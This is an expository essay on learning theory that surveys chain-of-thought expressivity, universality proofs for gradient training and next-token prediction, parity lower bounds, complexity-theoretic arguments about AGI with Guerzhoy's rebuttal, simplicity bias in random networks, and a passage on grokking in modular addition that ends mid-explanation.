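*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the length of its chain of thought. A chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little. If the chain can be as long as the input, a slightly generalised transformer can handle every tracking task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the chain's length can be any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the class P, the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*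 reports that Li and colleagues found a similar gain for transformers with fixed-precision numbers.

A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can represent any efficient program. This takes serial compute, meaning steps performed one after another while the model works on a problem, and a larger network can't always replace it. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and a model that hasn't learned which intermediate steps to write gains nothing from having room for them.

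### Gradient descent as an imitation of other algorithms

Abbe and Sandon proved that, in one sense, gradient training can in principle learn everything that is learnable at all. If some algorithm learns a family of yes/no functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then some network of polynomial size learns the same family almost as accurately when trained by stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. The network's starting weights do not depend on which function in the family is the target.

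The proof works by building the other algorithm into the network. Most of the network is a fixed circuit that does the algorithm's calculations, and its neurons output 2 for true and −2 for false. An AND neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, so its total is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The slope of a neuron's response is exactly zero for totals above 3/2 or below −3/2, so gradient descent never changes the weights that lead into these neurons.

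The algorithm also needs memory, and each memory unit stores one bit as the sign of a weight. The fixed circuit selects which bits to change and opens a path from those units to the output. Abbe and Sandon set the step size so that one gradient step turns the weight into its exact negative. When the network's output is right, the error and its slope are zero, so no weight can change. During the learning phase, the network therefore picks an answer at random and outputs the opposite. It records the example whenever the answer it picked was right, which happens about half the time, so it needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

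In Abbe and Sandon's method, a person builds the learning algorithm into the network's starting weights. Gradient descent only writes to memory and does none of the searching. In their parity example, where the task is to tell whether the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, the built-in circuit stores examples until it can solve for the answer with linear algebra.

The construction also has at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, which Abbe and Sandon call "impractically large". They note that a different activation function would reduce the minimum to about 1,000, so size is not the main objection to it.

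They add that one starting network could work for every family that is learnable within a fixed polynomial budget, if it imitated a general procedure for finding learning algorithms. Then nobody would have to know the right algorithm beforehand. But the obvious general procedure is to run many learning programs and keep the one that does best, which takes the same exponential amount of compute as Levin search.

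Real networks start from random weights, a case Abbe and Sandon treat as a separate question. They see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. The theorem matters mostly for impossibility proofs. Any proof that gradient training fails at a learnable task needs further assumptions, for instance about the starting weights, the noise or the number of examples averaged in each step.

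### Learning from text that contains the steps

Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it. A linear predictor has no hidden layers and scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far. It can learn such functions because the dataset includes the intermediate steps of the calculation.

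On its own, such a predictor can't even compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. It can if it may write one token in between:

1. Write *z* = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 2, and 0 otherwise.
2. Answer 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*z* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing one token at each step turns a sum into a yes-or-no decision, which provides the nonlinearity that the network lacks. The general proof rewrites a program that runs for *T* steps as a circuit of these threshold decisions, with a number of gates polynomial in *T*, and the network writes one token for each gate.

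Learning is easy because the training text shows the correct value of every gate, which splits one hard problem into many linear classifications that standard methods solve efficiently. Each step must be very reliable, however. In Malach's argument, the error rate at each position can be at most 0.001% if a chain of 1,000 tokens is to go wrong at most 1% of the time.

Malach's theorem assumes a dataset that includes the target program's intermediate steps. In the proof, a predictor that already simulates the program generates this dataset, so the program has to exist before anyone can produce the training text. Malach says that acquiring such data may be expensive or impossible. Without the intermediate steps, no method can efficiently learn all efficient programs from their inputs and outputs.

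Malach also shows that a model can use fewer intermediate steps if it is trained with more compute. For parity over *n* bits, a predictor that combines up to *k* bits per token needs a chain of about *n*/*k* tokens, and the compute needed to train it with gradient methods grows roughly as (*n*/*k*)ᵏ. Combining 100 bits two at a time takes about 50 tokens and training compute of the order of 2,500. Combining them ten at a time takes only about ten tokens, but the training compute rises to the order of 10¹⁰, about four million times as much.

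Malach trained a simple network with 775 million weights and no attention (the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) to multiply two four-digit numbers. The training text spelled out the whole multiplication algorithm. After 17 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights trained on similar worked examples, scored the same, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 5.3%.

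The comparison with GPT-4 is not a fair test of network designs, because GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Malach also used three-quarters of all possible pairs for training, added special tokens for products of single digits and tested only numbers of the same length. The experiment does show how well a weak learner can perform when people write out the method for it.

A follow-up paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), extends this kind of guarantee from linear predictors to transformers, and to problems longer than those in training, for synthetic tasks similar to the cup game. This partly addresses the worry that a network only learns the cases it has seen, but somebody has already defined the steps of these tasks.

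Malach concludes that if any program could produce general intelligence, training a simple next-token predictor could in theory produce it too, "given the appropriate data". Human text provides some of that data, but people usually publish their results without most of the reasoning that led to them. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can supply the missing reasoning, but only if the model sometimes finds a chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

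### Learning as a saving of search time

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) examines how much data helps with finding such a chain. It assumes that a program can check every proposed answer. Levin search will then eventually find a correct answer even if the solver has learned nothing, so in this framework the purpose of learning is to save time.

Suppose a model gives probability ν(*h*) to a chain of thought *h* that solves the task in *T* tokens. Finding *h* by guessing takes about 1/ν(*h*) attempts of *T* tokens each, so Achille and Soatto measure the search time as *T*/ν(*h*), which they call proper time. Training on data *D* changes the probability to ν(*h*|*D*), which speeds up the search by a factor of ν(*h*|*D*)/ν(*h*). If training raises the probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰, the search becomes 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times faster.

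Their main theorem states this in terms of information:

log₂(speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*) = *K*(*h*) − *K*(*h*|*D*),

where *K*(*h*|*D*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *h* when it has access to *D*. As in Levin search, each bit of guidance halves the search, and here the guidance is the information that the data shares with the solution. A hint in the prompt works in the same way, and ten useful bits make the search about 1,000 times faster.

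Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows from simple algebra once they have defined proper time. It gives an upper limit, because the ideal compression in the formula is incomputable. It doesn't include the compute used for training, or show that gradient descent extracts the shared information. It also assumes a good search procedure around the model. Sampling chains to the end until one succeeds can take infinitely long on average, because a few chains may never finish. In practice, the harness therefore has to divide time among several unfinished attempts.

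The theorem has a surprising consequence for simple worlds. If past and future tasks are independent draws from a process with a description of *K* bits, the data can never provide more than *K* bits of speed-up, however much of it there is. Simplicity makes a process easy to predict, but leaves little to learn that would shorten later searches. Achille and Soatto therefore need real data to be inexhaustibly complex. They assume a version of Hilberg's law, according to which the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing as a power β of its length, with β about 0.8 for natural language. After training on *n* tokens, the speed-up in bits for a chain of *T* tokens is then

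*T*^β − β*T*/*n*^(1−β).

They estimate that chains of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 tokens of training data, and admit that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch. The estimate also conflicts with their formula, in which the data needed to approach the maximum grows as *T*^(1/(1−β)). With β = 0.8, this is *T*⁵, or 10²⁰ tokens, far more text than exists. If all the constants are 1, 100,000 tokens provide only about half of the maximum of 1,585 bits. Ten trillion tokens fall about 20 bits short, which still makes search about a million times slower than the best possible. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why search can need far more compute to make up for a small gap in learned information.

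The more time a solver has, the less it needs to learn from data. With unlimited time, it needs to learn nothing. A chess program, for example, could search every line of play to the end. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime and warn that, as models are given more time, they could score better on tests while relying less on what they have learned. They recommend rewarding models for speed as well as accuracy. Their curve for this effect is a sketch based on theory and does not show measured results.

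### Circuits and programs

Skalse objects that neural networks resemble circuits, whereas intelligence needs hypotheses that resemble programs. A program can apply the same operation to whatever a variable contains, so the single instruction "copy each bit" works for a number of any length. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the first bit doesn't carry over to the last.

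A commenter on the post replied that chain of thought lets neural networks run programs, and asked what brains have that these networks lack, since brains are also finite networks of neurons. Skalse answered that the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent. A laptop is also finite, he argued, but is better described as a programmable machine than as a fixed circuit. Which description fits depends on how the parts are connected, and in a neural network the design and the training algorithm determine the connections. He granted that attention and chain of thought bring networks much closer to reasoning with variables, but did not know whether that was close enough.

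A transformer that answers immediately can compute only what a shallow circuit can, but Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one with a long enough chain of thought can run any polynomial-time program. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, unlike the network in the copying example.

The objection about training is harder to answer. Skalse argues that program-like hypotheses are useful because they handle cases the learner has never seen, so the benefit is lost if the network acquires them only after seeing every kind of case. He gives the example of an enormous random forest, a learner that combines many decision trees, trained to predict text. The forest would also keep improving with more data, but he thinks few people expect it to become generally intelligent. It might predict well by using a vast collection of shallow rules, and so might a language model. The reader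 thought even the forest could plausibly become generally intelligent, because any learner would have to develop reasoning to predict text well enough.

Their disagreement is about inductive bias. Many programs predict the same training text about equally well, but some reason while others rely on shallow rules. The theorems show that a transformer can learn the programs that reason if someone chooses the starting weights or writes out the steps. They do not determine which kind gradient descent will find when a transformer starts from random weights and trains on ordinary text.

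## Proofs that some learning problems are too hard for training

Theorists have found tasks that ordinary gradient training cannot learn in a reasonable time, even though a small network can represent the solution and a few dozen examples are enough to identify it. The simplest of these tasks is parity. They are the strongest mathematical support for the sceptic's premise that compute alone does not guide training toward a solution.

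### The parity puzzle

The learner sees a string of random bits and has to determine whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, and a string has 1s in positions 2 and 9 and a 0 in position 5, the answer is even, whatever the other bits are.

There are 19,600 ways to choose three hidden positions from 50, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25. Finding the right choice takes very little data because each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Fifteen examples are nearly enough to identify three hidden positions, and 47 are nearly enough for 25.

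The search is hard because a nearly correct guess scores no better than an entirely wrong one. Suppose the learner guesses positions 2 and 5 but misses 9. Its answer is right when bit 9 is 0 and wrong when bit 9 is 1, so it scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. With 25 hidden positions, a guess that includes 24 of them also scores 50%. Moravec's design by stages needed a way to judge each partial design, and accuracy doesn't provide one in parity.

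### Why the gradient carries so little information

Gradient descent adjusts weights instead of guessing positions, but it runs into the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient depends on the hidden positions. Let *p*(*x*) be the network's output and *h*(*x*) the correct label, 1 for even and −1 for odd. With the squared loss ½(*p* − *h*)², the slope for a weight *w*, averaged over all inputs, is

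average of *p* × ∂*p*/∂*w* − average of *h* × ∂*p*/∂*w*.

Only the second term depends on which positions count. It measures how strongly the parity *h* correlates with ∂*p*/∂*w*, the effect of a small change in *w* on the output.

Any two different parities have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions. An arrow of length 1 can't point mostly north, mostly east and mostly upwards at once, because the squares of its components add up to 1. In the same way, ∂*p*/∂*w* can't correlate strongly with many parities at once. If there are |*H*| possible targets, this gives

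Var ≤ *G*²/|*H*|,

where Var is the variance of the gradient from one target to another and *G*² is a limit on the average squared size of ∂*p*/∂*w*, added up over all the weights.

The part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore typically at most 1/140 of *G* with three hidden positions among 50, and at most one part in 11 million with 25. A training run estimates the gradient from *m* examples, with an error of about *G*/√*m*. By a rough calculation, the error shrinks to the size of that part after about 20,000 examples in the first case and 10¹⁴ in the second, which in both cases is about one example for every candidate.

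The bound applies to every network design, including wider and deeper ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer ten times as wide as the input, which is large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time. Shamir proved in 2016 that the gradient is just as uninformative for some targets whose inputs aren't bits, namely periodic functions, such as a sine wave, of a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs.

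The argument comes from Michael Kearns's work on statistical queries. Kearns considered learners that request only averages over the data, each with a small error, and never examine individual examples. A gradient averaged over many examples is a query of this kind. Another is the share of odd labels among strings with a 1 in position 7, which is one half for every target except the one where position 7 alone counts. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner needs on the order of *n*ᵏ noisy queries to find *k* hidden positions among *n*, although about *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify them.

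A method that works with individual examples can easily solve parity. Each example is an equation, and combining equations eliminates unknowns. If 110 is odd and 010 is even, subtracting the second from the first shows that 100 is odd, so position 1 counts and position 2 doesn't. For 50 positions, the method needs slightly more than 50 examples and roughly 125,000 elementary steps, even if 25 positions count. A person who knows to use algebra therefore spares the learner a search that extra compute could hardly make feasible.

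The algebra fails if even a small share of the labels is wrong, because errors build up as equations combine. Barak and colleagues report that theorists believe any method for solving the noisy version needs a number of steps exponential in *k*, and that several encryption schemes rely on this belief.

Abbe and Sandon point out that the 2017 result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity, because the gradients on a list of single examples contain enough information to reconstruct the target. Their own network uses that information, but only because they built the necessary linear algebra into its starting weights.

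### How ordinary training learns sparse parities

The lower bound allows training to succeed when few positions count. Barak and colleagues trained many small networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits (*n*) with two, three or four hidden positions (*k*). The networks ranged from a single neuron with an unusual response curve to two-layer networks and a simplified transformer, and all started from random weights. Within 100,000 steps, each design reached 100% accuracy in at least five of 25 attempts at some learning rate, although the transformer and the narrowest networks needed larger batches of examples. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, which is the kind of growth the lower bound requires.

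In most of these runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly fell. This looks like blind search with a lucky hit, but several findings count against that explanation:

- None of a million runs finished far ahead of the rest. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some of the runs should have been lucky.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they saw different examples.
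- Widening the network soon stopped helping. In a random search, a network ten times as wide would test ten times as many guesses, but on strings of 40 bits with three hidden positions, training time levelled off.

Barak and colleagues instead found a faint signal in the gradient from the beginning. If each bit is coded as 1 or −1, the label is the product of the hidden bits. For a neuron that is active when its inputs add up to zero or more, the gradient for a position depends on how well the label multiplied by that position's bit correlates with the neuron's activity. With four hidden positions, multiplying the label by a hidden bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of three bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of five. The neuron's activity is a majority vote of its inputs, which correlates better with a product of three bits than with a product of five, so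 the hidden positions' weights get slightly larger gradients. About *n*³ examples are enough to detect the difference, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Training then amplifies the difference step by step, long before the error starts to fall.

This is evidence that gradients can guide training without human help, because these networks had no built-in information that only a few positions mattered. But the guidance weakens quickly as *k* grows. Among 1,000 positions, there are about 1.7 × 10⁸ sets of three and 1.9 × 10¹⁷ sets of seven. If the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of sets, the billion-fold increase that McCarthy considered would let a learner that can find three hidden positions find only six. Even six may be too high, since Barak and colleagues found that the scaling got worse for longer strings.

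### Intermediate steps in the data

Training data that shows the steps of the calculation makes the problem much easier to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with groups of *k* small images, each containing one straight line. The label for each group was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. One network trained only on the final label, while another with the same design also trained on the slope of each line. The first made much slower progress, and none for larger groups, even though it had 20,000 training steps and the second had only 2,500.

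*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves this, extending work by Wies and colleagues on recurrent networks. Without intermediate steps, any gradient method of limited precision needs many updates to learn parity from a limited set of examples. When the training loss also covers the parities of smaller groups of the hidden positions, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update. This result assumes that the transformer is given the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. A transformer that has to generate the whole chain itself can still learn efficiently if it can use additional data to check its intermediate steps.

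Intermediate steps make learning easier by reducing the number of possibilities the learner must consider. Suppose the answer is the parity of 25 hidden positions out of 50, and each training example also shows the parity of the first two hidden positions, then of the first three, and so on. There are 1,225 possible pairs for the first step. Each later step adds one position, with at most 48 to choose from. In total, the learner considers 2,076 possibilities instead of 1.3 × 10¹⁴. In the units of Levin search, the intermediate steps provide about 36 bits of guidance. Malach's trade-off between chain length and the computation needed for training has the same cause.

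However, writing out these steps requires already knowing the hidden positions. Checking the final answer is not enough, because a chain of thought that tracks 24 of the 25 positions gets the same reward as one that tracks none. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards therefore has the same problem as gradient descent unless the checker also rewards intermediate steps.

How hard a parity is to learn also depends on the data, because the inputs can provide guidance without anyone intending it. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the bits are not uniformly random. Suppose each bit is 0 in 90% of the strings. A guess that misses one hidden position is then wrong only when that bit is 1, so it scores 90%, and a guess that misses two scores 82%. Accuracy rises with each correct position, so the learner can find them one at a time.

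### Cryptographic hardness

Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that if certain standard encryption systems are secure, no efficient method can learn to predict the outputs of some classes of small programs even slightly better than guessing. This includes methods that examine individual examples. One of these classes is shallow threshold circuits, a simple kind of neural network.

With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt messages, so a learner can make any number of pairs of encrypted and original messages. The program that decrypts the messages is short, because it only needs the secret key and a standard procedure. If a learner found a program that predicts even one bit of new messages reasonably well, it would break the encryption.

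This means no learner can feasibly learn everything, but it doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people can't work out a secret key from examples either.

### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much broader argument that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They criticise companies and researchers who treat general intelligence as inevitable. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data and can use any present or future learning method.

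Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and *B* is the set of possible behaviours. For each situation, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that a person might show. The engineer can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, and must find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

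The fraction on the right is the score from choosing behaviours at random. The margin ε(*n*) has to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large *n* it is at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The method also needs only a non-negligible probability of succeeding. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and *n* is 1,000, a score of 50.1% could be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such weak requirements so that a proof that no method can meet them would also cover more demanding versions of the task.

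The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can sample pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* bits and *y* has one, and knows that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* perfectly.
- No program of at most *k* bits is right with a probability above ½ + 2^(−*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If δ is ½ and *n* is 10,000, the permitted edge over chance is about 10⁻³⁰. Although the two cases are very far apart, Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no efficient method can always tell which one holds. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved it efficiently could be used to solve many other problems that theorists consider infeasible.

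Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a feasible method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method many times on samples from the distribution.
3. Test each resulting program on new samples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If it does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

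If a perfect program exists, the learning method has some chance of finding a better-than-chance program on each run, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If no program does better than chance, every run fails. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance with high probability in polynomial time. This contradicts the problem's hardness, so no such learning method can exist, assuming that NP-hard problems are infeasible.

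From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to human-level situations will consume astronomical resources, and that any systems built in the next few decades will be mere "decoys". They extend the conclusion to language, reasoning and perception taken separately. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

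### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of *D* changes during the argument, from the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account to any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. Step 1 needs the broader meaning because it feeds arbitrary data to the learning method. A method that could learn human behaviour but failed on other data would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's result.

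Read literally, the theorem shows that no feasible method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program generates. Guerzhoy accepts this but points out that theorists have known something similar since Valiant's work in 1984. The theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would equally imply that no feasible method can learn to classify those photographs, which convolutional networks learned to do in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a machine can clearly learn.

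Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict *D* to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Guerzhoy notes that they present this as significant. He replies that the restriction still allows much that isn't human behaviour, such as strings of symbols no person would produce and the output of cryptographic functions. Human data has much more structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A valid proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that the hard cases fit that definition.

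One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include the hard functions too. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down their working and the data includes it, the task may become easy to learn, as parity does with intermediate steps. If the data omits the working, the task may be unnatural. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once, but failing at that is little evidence of a lack of intelligence.

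Guerzhoy also thinks a proof would have to deal with inductive bias, since a learner's biases could happen to suit human behaviour. He doesn't prove that such a learner exists or claim that learning human behaviour is feasible.

His objection to the proof seems decisive. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because the engineer in their proof has perfect data and only a very low standard to meet. But they also make the task harder than the real one by requiring the method to work on data that has nothing to do with people, so the result isn't a lower bound.

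They also argue that experience supports the theorem, since AI systems that seem human-like in casual tests often differ from people in rigorous ones. Many systems do, but this would also happen if learning were feasible and merely unfinished. The stronger prediction, that systems can't even beat chance by a useful margin, fits badly with existing language models. If *B* is the set of all strings of 100 characters, a model that answers in ordinary sentences is far above chance, because hardly any of those strings are things a person would write. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the failure appears only in sufficiently complex situations, but the theorem doesn't determine how complex they have to be.

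### Worst cases and the problems the world poses

An NP-hard problem can still have many easy cases. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability (SAT), the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is true. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is an efficient method for 2-SAT, in which each condition involves only two variables. The hardness of SAT in general is therefore little guide to how hard a particular list is. Hardness results also describe how the required computation grows over an infinite family of problems, whereas human behaviour is one case of a particular size.

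The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora makes a similar point about mathematics, according to SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*. Some proofs may be too long for any machine to find in a reasonable time, but an AI system would be superhuman if it could prove everything people have proved and more. People have proved only a small subset of all theorems, and probably not the hardest ones.

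A worst-case theorem shows only that some cases are hard, but the parity result shows that gradient training fails on nearly every parity with many hidden positions. That covers only an artificial family of problems, in which the inputs are uniformly random, all sets of positions are equally likely and a partial answer scores no better than chance. Evolution also works by small changes, and it could hardly have produced human brains if no partial design had given an advantage.

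*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, which means finding a rule that is right on every input, not just on most inputs like those in training. By this standard, a network that has learned only the common cases has not learned the task. A missing step or position is most likely to go unnoticed in rare cases. The paper also accepts that no learner can generalise to every kind of new data. People make mistakes in long calculations too, so human-level ability can't require perfect accuracy on everything.

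Barak and colleagues leave open how much real tasks, such as those in language processing and program synthesis, involve searches like parity. If a task does, and neither the data nor a checker signals partial progress, a thousand times more compute would let gradient training find only a few more hidden positions.

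## Experiments on what training finds in small networks

Parity is an artificial task in which a partial answer gets no credit, so it is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. Researchers have also studied small networks on tasks with a known correct rule, where they can count the wrong rules that fit the same examples. These networks start from random weights, and their training data doesn't include intermediate steps. The results bear on which program gradient descent finds when many fit the training data equally well, a question the universality theorems left open.

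### Random weights favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis examined what networks compute before any training. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one output, also 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

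Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one appeared in roughly 1% of draws. If this pattern continues across all the functions, the most likely one is about 10³⁹ times as probable as the least likely.

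The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and scored its complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns found when reading the string from left to right. All the common functions scored low. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and so did other ways of drawing the weights. The tendency of randomly drawn weights to produce simple functions is called simplicity bias.

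Solomonoff's prior favours short programs in much the same way. Among all 100-bit strings, 2⁴⁰ times as many begin with a given 20-bit program as with a given 60-bit one, because the bits after the program can take any value. Networks have a similar redundancy. If a neuron never activates, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network computes.

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect the two cases with a general bound, *P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*)+*b*), where *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of function *f*, and *a* and *b* don't depend on *f*. The bound proves that any strong bias has to favour simple functions, but not that a network is biased, so the experiment was needed.

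They expect the bias to change little as a network grows, once it is large enough to express every function. This would be a problem for Branwen's suggestion that bigger networks are more biased towards simpler solutions. But they inferred this from the bound and the pattern of probabilities in a small network. For a larger convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, they showed only that the bias exists, not that it stays the same as the network grows.

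### Weakening the bias

A network could favour simple functions and still do well on new inputs for some other reason. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by weakening the preference for simple functions in a ten-layer network with an S-shaped response curve called tanh. When the random starting weights of such a network are large, its behaviour becomes chaotic and the preference gets weaker. In networks that replace negative values with zero, as most modern ones do in some form, the size of the starting weights made hardly any difference.

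Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with small starting weights did well when the target function was simple, and the one with large starting weights did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

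Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The network still overfitted because the bias did not offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the probability falls by a factor of only 1.8 per bit (a made-up figure), functions with 100 more bits of complexity are, taken together, about 38,000 times as likely. In the network with small starting weights, the bias offset the growth almost exactly.

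According to classical learning theory, engineers should match the size of a model to the difficulty of the task, because a model that can express too much will fit the noise in its data. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the random learner's error rose steadily, but the strongly biased network's error barely changed. So an engineer who uses such a network doesn't need to know in advance how complex the answer is, which removes one kind of human guidance that older methods depended on.

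Someone still chose the response curve and the scale of the weights, but these general choices take few bits to specify and contain no information about the target. Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to why oversized networks generalise at all. They treat how to improve a working network as a separate question, for which differences in design matter a good deal.

### Guessing the weights instead of training them

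If a network's design already favours simple functions, it isn't obvious what gradient descent adds. One way to find out is to replace it with a guess-and-check learner, which draws random weights until a draw fits every training example. The chance that it ends up with a fitting function *f* is *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*), where *P*(*f*) is the share of random draws that compute *f* and *P*(*S*) is the share that fit the training set *S*. Any preference among the fitting functions then comes from the network's design and the way the weights are drawn.

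Mingard and colleagues report that an earlier study found roughly the same probabilities for this kind of sampling as for stochastic gradient descent, across many datasets and network designs. The two methods also matched closely in their own seven-bit networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that networks also generalise well when trained without gradients, and that changing the type of gradient descent changed the results by a few percent at most in the comparisons they cite.

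Guess-and-check and gradient descent differ mainly in speed. By the 1/(89*r*) rule, guess-and-check needs about 90 draws to hit the most common seven-bit function, but most functions rank around 10³⁸ or lower, and hitting a particular one of those takes about 10⁴⁰ draws. Gradient descent can fit even complicated data quickly. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that networks could memorise random labels for photographs in not much more time than they needed to fit the true labels. In these experiments, then, the design of the network mostly determines which solution training finds, and the gradient makes finding one practical. Both are guidance in the sceptic's sense, but neither contains human knowledge of the task.

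How far this extends to large networks is disputed. A forum comment entitled *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* argues that sampling from all the weights that fit the data is typically a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, which only moves to nearby settings. Nobody can properly sample the weights of a large network. A practical approximation would probably move from its starting point to the nearest good fit and stay there, so it would resemble gradient descent even if true sampling did not. I think this is a fair concern for large networks, but less so for networks with seven-bit inputs.

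 Parity already shows that gradient descent can miss a short rule, so the match can't hold for every task.

### How a network learned clock arithmetic

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The training data contained the pairs and their answers, such as 32 + 41 = 73, but no method for computing them.

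Training went through three stages:

1. The network soon got every training pair right, but did no better than chance on the others. It had memorised the answers.
2. For a long time, more training seemed to change nothing. The training error was already close to zero.
3. Within a few thousand steps, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from chance to nearly 100%.

Power and colleagues had described this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking. Nanda and colleagues found out what had changed by reading the weights. The network had arrived at a method based on trigonometry:

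1. It places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this for a handful of different values of *k*.
2. It combines the two numbers with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. This adds the angles, and going past a full turn brings the sum back to the start, as on a clock.
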